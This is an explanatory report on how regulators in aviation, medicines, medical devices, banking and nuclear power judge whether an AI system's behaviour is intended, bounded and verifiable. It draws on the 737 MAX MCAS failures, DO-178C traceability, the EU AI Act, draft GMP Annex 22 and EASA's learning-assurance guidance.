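# Demonstrating to regulators that an AI system's behaviour is intended, bounded and verifiable

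## What regulators mean by intended, bounded and verifiable behaviour

In most countries, a company may not sell a medicine, carry passengers in a new type of aircraft or start up a nuclear reactor until a public authority has accepted evidence that the product is fit for its use. The developer supplies this evidence and the authority judges it, seldom doing the testing itself. Software has been part of such products for decades, and engineers have established methods for producing evidence about it. These methods are poorly suited to AI models, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and regulators in several industries are still deciding what to accept instead.

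Regulators want an AI system's behaviour to have three properties. Behaviour is *intended* when the system serves the purpose its developer wrote down beforehand. It is *bounded* when it stays within stated limits on the situations in which people use the system, and on how often and how badly it may go wrong. It is *verifiable* when somebody other than the developer can check from the evidence that it is intended and bounded.

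"Intended, bounded and verifiable" summarises requirements that each industry words differently. PIC/S is the scheme through which medicines inspectorates coordinate their standards. Its draft guideline on AI in drug manufacturing, *Annex 22*, would require manufacturers to describe a model's "intended use" and "input sample space" and fix "acceptance criteria" before acceptance testing starts. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve told banks to document their models, arrange independent validation and keep monitoring performance, as described in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), a paper on applying lessons from aviation's software rules to AI governance.

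An output counts as intended only if it fits a purpose that was documented beforehand. This *intended purpose* is the use that the developer names for the system; medicines regulators speak of intended use, and aviation engineers speak of intended function. A developer who sees a surprising output and decides that she likes it has not shown that it was intended.

Developers also need to write bounds down in advance. The *operating domain* is the stated set of inputs and conditions under which the system has to work, and an *acceptance criterion* is a pass mark the developer sets before testing begins. Saying that a system "usually" works well sets no bound until someone attaches a condition or a number to "usually". In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reserve the word "assurance" for a justified claim that failures will not exceed some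 limit, such as one in a million uses. They welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable but do not count it as assurance, because without a stated limit there is nothing definite to check.

The *assessor* is whoever judges the evidence. This may be a regulator, an inspector, an accredited certification body or, in a bank, an internal team separate from the people who built the model.

### Verification and validation

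*Verification* is checking that a system meets its written requirements, and *validation* is checking that it does what its users need in real use. Verification compares the system with a document, which Bloomfield and Rushby note engineers can in principle do with perfect accuracy. Validation cannot be perfectly accurate, because it compares the system with the world. They think the hardest and most error-prone part of the job is often stating what the environment will be like.

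Usage is loose. Machine-learning engineers tune a model during development using a "validation dataset", which has nothing to do with validation in the sense above.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the standard example of how widely the results of verification and validation can differ. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original logic. With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down whenever the measured angle passed a threshold. If the pilots corrected this and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five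 seconds later.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS responded to the false reading more than 20 times in six minutes, as its activation logic prescribed, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor falsely read about 59 degrees higher than the right, and the crash killed 157 people.

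The error was in the hazard rating rather than the code. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which sits below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" on the scale, and the rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. In choosing it, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement, counter it at once and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer the way MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor. The pilots therefore never experienced the other effects of a false reading, which include a violently shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing then had to verify the supporting systems against the requirements for a "major" hazard, and however carefully its engineers did that, they could not have found that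 the rating itself was wrong.

The NTSB found that the crews of both accident flights, and of the Lion Air flight just before the first accident, did not react as Boeing had assumed. Indonesia's investigators also concluded in their final report that the assumptions about crew response "turned out to be incorrect" (quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

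The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel of aviation authorities, examined the certification file. According to its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing had carried the assumptions over from earlier aircraft "without formal validation". The panel also found that Boeing had analysed the safety of MCAS against Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D extended the software to low speeds, and the aircraft was certified to Revision E, but the panel could find no safety analysis of the MCAS software for any revision after C.

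The House Transportation Committee of the US Congress concluded in 2020 that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, so verification had also failed somewhere. But the repair shows that the larger fault was in the requirements themselves. Boeing changed them so that both sensors must agree before MCAS activates, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and the pilot can always overpower it with the control column. Testing against the old requirements would not have produced these new ones.

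The panel's findings also bear on "verifiable", because evidence that an outsider could check in theory is worth little if no outsider has the time or knowledge to check it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, which it oversaw with an office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers. JATR concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on it was adequate. Delegation of this kind is normal, and the panel did not object to it in principle.

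### How conventional software complies

The usual method is to break a broad requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each. *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance*, a Bank of England staff working paper (Bakkar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), gives an example from banking. The broadest requirement is that a system determine whether a customer is creditworthy. To do that, the system must capture the customer's details and turn them into a score. These requirements break down further into recording identity, income and credit agency reports, calculating a probability of default by a method that people chose in advance, and producing a score that the bank can use to set loan terms.

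Each low-level requirement gets its own tests. To check the default calculation, testers can run it on past customers, vary one factor at a time, or enter extreme cases and see whether the result is suitably high or low. They also check that the software rejects malformed data, and they test the components both individually and together. If an output is wrong, an engineer can usually find the component responsible and correct it. Software that passes is "verified", which for Bakkar and colleagues means that it works as intended *for the specified cases*, so any other cases remain unchecked.

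Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same process from the side of safety engineering. Engineers analyse what could go wrong, write requirements that would prevent it, and validate those requirements. Three verification tasks follow:

- *Intent*: the detailed specifications are correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- *Correctness*: the code is correct and complete with respect to the specifications.
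- *Innocuity*: anything in the code that no requirement called for does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is easy to overlook. A programmer who needs two trigonometric functions typically installs a whole mathematical library, and someone must then show that the rest of the library is harmless. Documented links must also connect each requirement, in both directions, to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. Engineers call this *traceability*, and aviation authorities demand its strictest form.

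With a trained model, the chain breaks between requirements and implementation. People choose a goal for the training and supply the data, and an optimisation program adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model applies, so a low-level requirement has no corresponding line of code. The European aviation regulator EASA, in a passage that Zietsman quotes, calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". A developer can measure how often the model meets a requirement on a sample of cases, but cannot identify the part of the model that makes it do so. A good score can also mislead. Bakkar and colleagues give the example of an image model that seems to recognise cats but may have learned to recognise couches, because every cat in its training pictures sat on or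 near one. Innocuity is affected most, because almost everything inside the model is something that no requirement called for.

A separate question is whether the system behaves the same way twice when given the same input. A *static model* has parameters that stay fixed during use, so it does not keep learning from the cases it processes. A model has *deterministic output* if identical inputs always give identical outputs, and *probabilistic output* if they may not. Most language models in everyday use are static but have probabilistic output, because the software picks each next word partly at random.

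Many neural networks behave deterministically. A frozen image classifier can return the same answer to the same picture every time and still have only a statistical link to its requirements. Zietsman conflates these two properties when he writes that a neural network does not satisfy aviation's assumption of deterministic behaviour. Repeatable output makes a test result easier to reproduce, but it does not explain the result or show that the classifier will get the next picture right.

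### Two systems in a drug factory

A factory that fills glass vials with an injectable drug might have two AI systems. One is a static, deterministic image classifier that accepts or rejects each vial based on a photograph. The other is a language model with probabilistic output that drafts assessments of *deviations*, the factory's term for departures from the approved process, such as a cold store that warmed up overnight. It uses the incident record to write a few paragraphs on what happened, the probable cause and whether the batch is affected. An employee reviews and signs the draft.

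The intended behaviour of the vial classifier is fairly clear. It should reject vials with cracks, particles or bad seals and accept sound ones. PIC/S would make a process expert responsible for the description, including all common and rare variations in the images, before acceptance testing starts. Some questions still need judgement, such as how faint a scratch can be and still count as a defect, but experts can settle them by example and record their decisions.

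The bounds start with the operating domain, which is the specific vials, product, camera and lighting. The manufacturer must also set pass marks, and overall accuracy is a poor basis for them. If 20 vials in a batch of 10,000 are defective, a classifier that accepts every vial is 99.8 per cent accurate but catches no defects. The manufacturer therefore needs separate figures for sensitivity, the share of defective vials that the classifier rejects, and specificity, the share of good vials that it accepts. It probably also needs a separate sensitivity figure for each type of defect. PIC/S adds that the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to measure how well its human inspectors perform, which it may never have done.

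An assessor can check all this without understanding the network. The factory keeps a set of test vials that were not used in training, with labels that several experts have confirmed, and retains both the vials and the records. An inspector can run the same images again and get the same answers. PIC/S also asks for a record of the features behind each decision, such as a heat map over the photograph, so that a reviewer can see whether the system rejected a vial because of a crack or because of a reflection beside it.

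The deviation drafter is harder at every point. Two competent employees would write different assessments of the same incident, and both might be good, so there is no single correct output to compare with. "Intended" has to be defined as a list of requirements for any acceptable draft: it must report the facts in the record, invent none, name every batch the incident could have affected, and give grounds if it calls the incident minor. Even a long list will miss something an experienced reader would object to.

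Its operating domain is also hard to bound. Incident records are free text, so "records of temperature deviations, in English, from this site" restricts the inputs far less than a fixed camera over a conveyor does. Limits on the output need to be graded by consequence, since a clumsy sentence is harmless but an overlooked batch could reach patients. One good draft is weak evidence because the system may produce a worse one from the same record tomorrow. The evidence has to describe the spread of drafts that each record can produce, and a person or another program has to grade them.

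PIC/S's draft would exclude language models from any use with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow them in less critical uses, with qualified staff always responsible for making sure that the output is suitable. The exclusion may be changed or dropped. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was still gathering expert evidence for the text in the summer of 2026, and *Annex 22*, GMP Publishing's trade-press notice of the agency's workshop, reports that the EMA is reassessing the exclusion.

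The deviation drafter could arguably fall on either side of that line. On paper, the employee makes the decision and the model only writes the draft. But if employees sign most drafts after a glance, the model is in effect deciding what happens to batches. The reviewer is then a safeguard whose performance somebody has assumed, much like the pilots in Boeing's hazard assessment. PIC/S partly anticipates this by saying that a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. For the deviation drafter, that means finding out whether reviewers catch a wrong draft at the end of a shift, when the previous forty were fine.

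## What the rules require in each sector

As of December 2026, most of the rules written specifically for trained models were not yet binding. The EU's AI Act had been law for more than two years, but its requirement that developers test high-risk systems against thresholds set in advance would not apply for another year. The corresponding rules for drug factories and aircraft were still drafts.

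In the meantime, older rules that don't mention AI still apply. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to draft specifications and records without adequate human review. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide, describes the letter as the agency's first to cite overreliance on AI in drug manufacturing.

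### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Others are safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys.

The Act calls the developer the *provider*. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its "specific context and conditions", as described in the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material. A provider therefore cannot keep the purpose narrow in the documentation while selling the system for wider uses. If the provider of the drug factory's deviation drafter claimed in a brochure that it could decide whether to release a batch, that use would become part of the intended purpose.

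The concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) points out that it fits general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT awkwardly, because such a system has no single purpose. A company that builds a high-risk product on one of these models still has to write down the product's purpose.

Article 9 covers risk management and testing, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must assess the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Before a system goes on the market, they must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. For a lending model, a metric might be the share of creditworthy applicants it turns down, and the threshold would be the highest share the provider will accept. The Act sets no figures and requires only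 that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable, so two providers of similar systems could choose different thresholds and both follow the wording.

Probabilistic thresholds suit language models fairly well, because testers can measure a failure rate even when the answers vary. Article 9 requires a system to "perform consistently" for its purpose, but it doesn't require identical outputs from identical inputs. Providers and assessors may well disagree about how much variation "consistently" allows.

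The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the requirements for accuracy and robustness. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, which gives the customer a stated bound to check the system against. Providers must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with a backup. Systems may continue learning after sale, but providers must control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

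The evidence goes into a technical file, which opens with the system's intended purpose and version, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. The annex as published by the European Union (2024) also lists the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data, metrics, test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". If something goes wrong later, the signature identifies who accepted the result.

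These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems built into products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements.

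Systems already on sale get further relief. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without additional obligations, provided the design stays materially unchanged. A provider that launches in November 2027 might therefore avoid the high-risk duties until its first big update, which may come soon for an AI product.

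The missing standards matter because the Act's wording is so general. Once the Commission has recognised a *harmonised standard*, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. *Danish Standards' Digital Omnibus for AI approved (2026)*, from Denmark's national standards body, describes where the standards stood in July 2026. Member states had approved the standard on quality management, with publication expected that summer. The drafts on risk management (Article 9), cybersecurity and logging were still out for public consultation. Drafts on bias and data quality had gone to the Commission, and Danish Standards expected consultations on them in September. Each standard needs the Commission's recognition after publication, so providers of stand-alone systems may have little time to work with the finished texts.

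The Omnibus also narrowed which systems count as safety components. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for convenience, efficiency or the non-safety side of quality control do not qualify. The test therefore relies heavily on the provider's own description, but according to Cooley's summary, a system is exempt from the high-risk duties on this ground only if its failure would pose no health or safety risk.

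Neither of the drug factory's systems is likely to be high-risk under the Act. Medicines law is not among the product laws that can make a system high-risk, and the Omnibus removed machinery, which would include an automated inspection line, from most of the high-risk provisions.

The Act does not exclude generative models from high-risk uses. It puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and since 2 December 2026 it has also banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks this ban, even without intending such output, if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. For this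 one class of content, providers therefore already need evidence of what a generative model, whatever its intended purpose, can be made to do.

### Medicines manufacturing

The drug factory's main obligations come from good manufacturing practice (GMP). EU legislation makes the principles of GMP binding, and a detailed guide explains how to meet them. Inspectors work from the guide, and although it is not legislation, a manufacturer that departs from it must be able to justify its alternative. Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the guide. A working group of inspectors at the EMA drafted it with PIC/S, according to the European Commission, and the consultation ran from July to October 2025.

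The draft rules out language models in critical applications and would let manufacturers use only static models with deterministic output there. A manufacturer that buys a model would have to hold and review the same documentation as one that trains its own. Some suppliers will probably resist sharing this documentation, because it describes how they trained and tested their product.

The description of intended use must cover the task, the range of inputs, any limitations, and any inputs that may be wrong or biased. Where relevant, the manufacturer divides the inputs into *subgroups*, such as types of defect, production sites or pieces of equipment, so that a good average does not hide a bad result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 defective test vials have cracks and the other 100 contain glass particles. A classifier that detects every cracked vial but only half of those with particles has an overall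 sensitivity of 95 per cent, which might pass, but a sensitivity of 50 per cent for particles.

The manufacturer can set a different pass mark for each subgroup. A model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, but this is only a minimum. If human inspectors miss a fifth of all particles, a model that also misses a fifth would meet this requirement, and the process expert would have to decide whether that result was acceptable for the intended use.

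Test data must represent the whole range of inputs, with enough cases in each subgroup for "adequate statistical confidence". The draft gives no sample sizes. Rare defects will be hard to cover, because a well-run factory produces few of them and PIC/S recommends against using generative AI to generate more examples. Manufacturers must also justify any test case they leave out.

The rules on independent test data are the strictest part of the draft. A developer who learns which test cases a model fails can adjust it until it passes them, without making it any better on new cases. The manufacturer must therefore collect the test data after training has finished, or set it aside before training starts. In the second case:

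- Staff who develop the model must never have had access to the test data.
- Access controls must protect the data, and a log must record who opened or changed it.
- No copies may exist outside the protected store.

The manufacturer must also record when and how often it has used each set of test data, which would reveal whether a team kept retesting the model until it passed. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. A company too small to keep these roles separate may let someone who has seen the data work on the model alongside a colleague who has not.

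Before testing, the manufacturer approves a plan containing the metrics, the pass marks and each step of the test. It must investigate any failure or departure from the plan and justify it in writing.

The draft has two further requirements for individual decisions. The first is a record of the features behind each result, which can use heat maps or statistical techniques such as SHAP and LIME that estimate how much each feature mattered. Someone must review these features before approving the test. Second, the system should log the model's *confidence score*, its estimate of how likely it is to be right, and the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided" when the score is very low. The draft does not require anyone to check that the scores are accurate. A model that reports 90 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time would rarely return "undecided" when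 it should.

Once the model is in use, the manufacturer monitors its performance and checks whether the inputs still fall within the described range. Any change to the model, the process or the objects examined, such as a new type of vial, requires a documented decision on whether to test again.

A manufacturer that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision must keep records of that person's reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output. A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* suggests that even reviewing every output can miss errors. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, advised a company whose AI tool read deviation reports and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every risk level, and each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months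 of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, although some should have been high.

The tool was trained on reports from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It gave a lower rating when words such as "sterile" were missing. Reviewing outputs one at a time was unlikely to expose this pattern. The draft's requirement to monitor inputs might have exposed it sooner, because reports from a packaging site were outside the tool's training data.

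Annex 22 is not yet final. In February, EMA (2026) told industry representatives that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI show that by June the expected date had moved to early 2027. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the text as a consultation draft.

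The consultation showed some support for allowing generative models in critical uses. In *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the notice for its summer workshop, EMA asks experts what evidence would show that safeguards around such a model are reliable. The agency also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

### Aviation

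The AI Act takes effect in aviation through the sector's own law. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) that would correspond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal was published for consultation and has no legal force yet.

EASA (2026) comes close to combining all three demands in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, where it describes AI assurance as evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should *not* be used for and whether the tests include abnormal and borderline conditions. It also suggests deciding which evidence the authority can review directly and which needs independent assessment. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely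 on the system. An AI tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need qualification if its outputs are used unchecked in safety work.

Guidance on newer techniques is at an earlier stage. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, covered AI that assists people or works alongside them. Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, extends to advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent. It also adds symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August. Large language models were among the emerging technologies on the programme for EASA's conference that September, which suggests that the agency has not yet settled how to assess them.

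Engineers will also need an industry standard that sets out the work in detail. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing one together, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its central concept is the *machine learning constituent*, a defined set of models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assess the constituent as a single item, so they can write requirements for the whole even though they cannot trace those requirements to individual parameters.

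The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learned from labelled examples and do not continue learning in use, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft. The highest *assurance level* it will cover is C. Aviation assigns these levels by the worst effect of a failure: level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures and C for major ones. Developers could not use the standard for a function at level A or B, however well the model performed in tests.

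The standard's limit on criticality is only as reliable as the hazard rating behind it. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which normally corresponds to level C, so a machine-learning version of MCAS could have met the limit. The first issue of the standard also leaves out human factors, although wrong assumptions about how pilots would react were central to the MAX accidents. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors.

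The first issue would not cover most language models, whatever their function, because developers usually finish training them with reinforcement learning, which SAE and EUROCAE intend to cover in a second issue.

The standard, ED-324, is late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming at the time to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which tracks the committee's work, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A report on applying it to reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

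### Medical devices, banking and nuclear power

In the United States, makers of most AI-enabled medical devices must show the FDA, before selling them, that each device is either safe and effective for its intended use or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These duties are set by law, but the FDA's guidance on meeting them is advisory. Its most comprehensive guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, came out as a draft in January 2025. The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and setting, keep test data separate from training data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device after launch. The agency has no general exclusion for generative models, and its Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to devices that use them.

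For 15 years, the standard reference on model risk for US banks was the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. Under it, banks had to show that a model's design suited its purpose, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and carry out independent validation and monitoring. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced it with revised guidance, SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope. Banks may still use language models and have a general duty to manage the risks, but they have less specific guidance on what evidence an examiner will accept.

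UK nuclear law has no separate test for AI. Operators need a site licence, and its conditions require them to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant or a change to it is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the safety case. ONR set out its approach to AI in April 2024 and published a joint paper with the US and Canadian regulators that September.

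The safety consultancy Adelard gave more detailed advice in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, written for ONR in March 2026. Adelard finds that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which makes it hard to analyse what could go wrong, and that testing can only partly compensate. It recommends examining the whole system, including the operators, before the AI component. It largely sets aside models that keep learning in use, because an operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe.

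Adelard does not rule out generative AI, and mentions uses from summarising plant data to drafting safety cases. It is particularly concerned about language models that write and test software. Commercial products will increasingly contain AI-written code, so it could enter a plant whose operator never chose to use AI. Adelard's report is advice to the regulator and does not bind operators.

### The regimes compared

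| Regime | Intended | Bounded | Verifiable | Force and status, December 2026 | Generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Purpose stated by the provider, including in sales material | Metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed before testing; declared accuracy | Technical file with test logs and signed reports | Binding law; duties apply from 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) and 2 August 2028 (in products) | Allowed; separate duties for general-purpose models |
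| EU GMP, draft Annex 22 | Detailed intended use, approved before acceptance testing | Described inputs; pass marks no lower than the process replaced | Independent test data, retained records, review of features | Draft guidance; final text expected early 2027 | Excluded from critical uses; exclusion under review |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 and Concept Paper | Intended function | Declared operational domain | Evidence in proportion to risk and reliance | Proposals; no legal force yet | Approach still under discussion |
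| ED-324/ARP6983 | Requirements set for the system and the machine learning constituent | Supervised, non-adaptive models; no higher than level C | Development objectives that vary with the safety effect | Draft industry standard; target date 31 December 2026 | Most language models outside the first issue |
| FDA, medical devices | Intended use | Performance overall and by patient group | Evidence submitted before sale | Binding law; advisory AI guidance, issued in draft in January 2025 | No general exclusion |
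| US banking, SR 26-2 | Model suited to its business purpose | Limits based on testing and monitoring | Independent validation and challenge | Supervisory guidance; replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 | Outside the guidance, but not banned |
| UK nuclear | Function claimed in the safety case | Limits justified in the safety case | ONR assesses the argument and evidence | Binding licence conditions; no AI-specific rule | No specific exclusion |

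## Tracing behaviour back to a stated intention

Aviation has the most exacting written method for showing that software does what it was intended to do. Its standard for airborne software, DO-178C, dates from 2011, and the FAA and EASA accept it as a way of meeting their rules. The number of objectives a developer must meet depends on the software's assurance level. Level A has the most, and level E, which covers software with no effect on safety, has none.

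### From requirement to code and back

Suppose an aircraft needs a warning for pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. In this invented example, engineers would work through five steps:

1. *System requirement.* The aircraft warns the crew when it is below 800 feet with the landing gear up.
2. *High-level software requirement*, which states what the software must do. It sounds the warning within one second of both conditions becoming true.
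3. *Low-level software requirement*, which states how. The software reads the altitude and the gear sensor ten times a second, and switches the warning on if the altitude is under 800 feet and the gear is up.
4. *Source code.* A programmer writes the few lines that do this, and a compiler turns them into instructions for the aircraft's computer.
5. *Tests.* At 700 feet with the gear up, the warning must sound. At 700 feet with the gear down, or at 900 feet with the gear up, it must stay silent. Further tests feed in abnormal values, such as a negative altitude.

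The engineers record links in both directions between each step and the next. Following the links forwards exposes requirements that nobody implemented or tested. Following them backwards exposes code that nobody asked for, which Zietsman points out is a defect even if it works.

To find such code, engineers run all the tests and record which parts of the program were never used. This works only if every test comes from a requirement. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) extends this rule to tests with abnormal values. A tester who wrote tests by reading the code would exercise the surplus lines too and never notice them. Suppose the record shows an unused line that mutes the warning when a maintenance switch is on. Either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line is left over from an earlier project. Left-over code is called *extraneous*, and the developer should remove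 it. Pothon describes an exception in which the code may stay in the source if the developer shows that it is absent from the program that runs, and has procedures to keep it out of later releases.

Higher levels require a more detailed record. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The three main tests above show this because the first two differ only in the gear, the first and third differ only in the altitude, and the result changes each time. Level A developers must also check any instructions the compiler added that have no counterpart in the source.

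Even this chain is weak at the top. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C implies but mostly leaves unwritten. It found that the standard seldom explains why its objectives are enough, and that the whole argument relies on system requirements and a safety assessment that come from outside the standard. The worst errors in the 737 MAX were in those requirements and that assessment.

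### The Overarching Properties

In December 2015 the FAA convened specialists to find a short list of properties that would justify approving any aircraft system, however it was built. They arrived at *intent*, *correctness* and *innocuity*, which *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) sets out for NASA. Bloomfield and Rushby's three tasks have the same names, and correctness and innocuity mean much the same in both: the product does what the written record says in all foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in it has no unacceptable effect on safety. Intent covers more here than in Bloomfield and Rushby's version, because the written record itself must be correct and complete with respect to the needs of stakeholders such as regulators and safety assessors.

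The wheels-up warning, which sounds when the landing gear is up below 800 feet, would go off on nearly every departure, because pilots usually raise the gear soon after take-off, well below that height. The software would still pass all its tests, and every traceability link would be in place. It would have correctness but lack intent, because the requirement it implements doesn't describe the behaviour people wanted.

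Innocuity is more lenient than DO-178C's rule on extraneous code, because it lets developers keep parts that nobody required if they can show that those parts do no harm. A neural network could hardly qualify otherwise. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes a case study of a network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The analysts established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative. Innocuity concerns effects on the aircraft, so engineers can sometimes establish it for a component they don't understand, provided that no reading it might give would lead to danger.

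The properties are not official guidance, and Holloway acknowledges that they are assumed to be sufficient. The working group tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 showed that the criteria were deficient, so the group turned to explicit arguments instead. An assessor therefore has no checklist and has to judge whether the argument is good.

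### Where the chain breaks

For the vial classifier, the first two steps look normal. The factory needs cracked vials kept out of the supply, so the software must reject pictures of cracked vials. A conventional team would next write down how to recognise a crack by its edges, width and contrast, whereas the machine-learning team collects labelled photographs.

Those photographs then serve as the low-level requirements, as Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain in their advice to the FAA, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. They add that, for tasks such as perception, engineers cannot readily trace a general requirement to the data as they can trace one written requirement to another. No one can point to the photographs that express the rule "hairline cracks near the neck count, scratches don't". If a technician mistakenly labels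 thirty scratched vials as cracked, those labels become part of the specification, even though no document records that anybody wanted them.

Adelard argues that engineers use AI because they cannot state the right output for every input. If they could, they would probably be able to program the function conventionally.

The chain of traceability is even weaker between the data and the network's parameters, which are numbers that nobody can read as a design. DO-178C looks for surplus code by measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. This would expose a forgotten maintenance switch in ordinary software, but it finds nothing in a neural network. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

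Faults are also harder to repair in a classifier than in conventional code, where a programmer who finds the faulty line can change it and retest what depends on it. Adelard warns that retraining the classifier because it missed a crack changes its behaviour on every input and may well introduce new errors.

### Learning assurance

EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and handles new inputs. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets out EASA's objectives for this work, though EASA does not consider it definitive.

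Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements getting more detailed down the left arm, code at the bottom and testing up the right arm. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. The W for the vial classifier would look roughly like this.

The team first writes requirements for the classifier as a whole, including its operating domain. It then writes requirements for the data, which specify how many examples of each defect to include, which cameras they come from, and who decides the labels. It collects the photographs, checks that they are accurate, complete and representative, and divides them into sets for training, tuning and testing. It keeps records that link each set to the original collection, and it confirms that the training process never had access to the test set.

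Next, the team chooses a type of network, trains it, and records the settings and software versions so that someone else can establish how the model was made. Then it tests the model against the requirements. EASA wants a quantified limit on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on the inputs it will meet in use. Engineers can't measure performance in use in advance, so they estimate it from the test set. If the classifier gets 99.5 per cent of the training photographs right and 98.9 per cent of the test photographs, the estimated gap is 0.6 percentage points. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test photographs resemble what the classifier will see in the factory. The team also checks *robustness*, meaning that a small disturbance to a picture does not change its classification.

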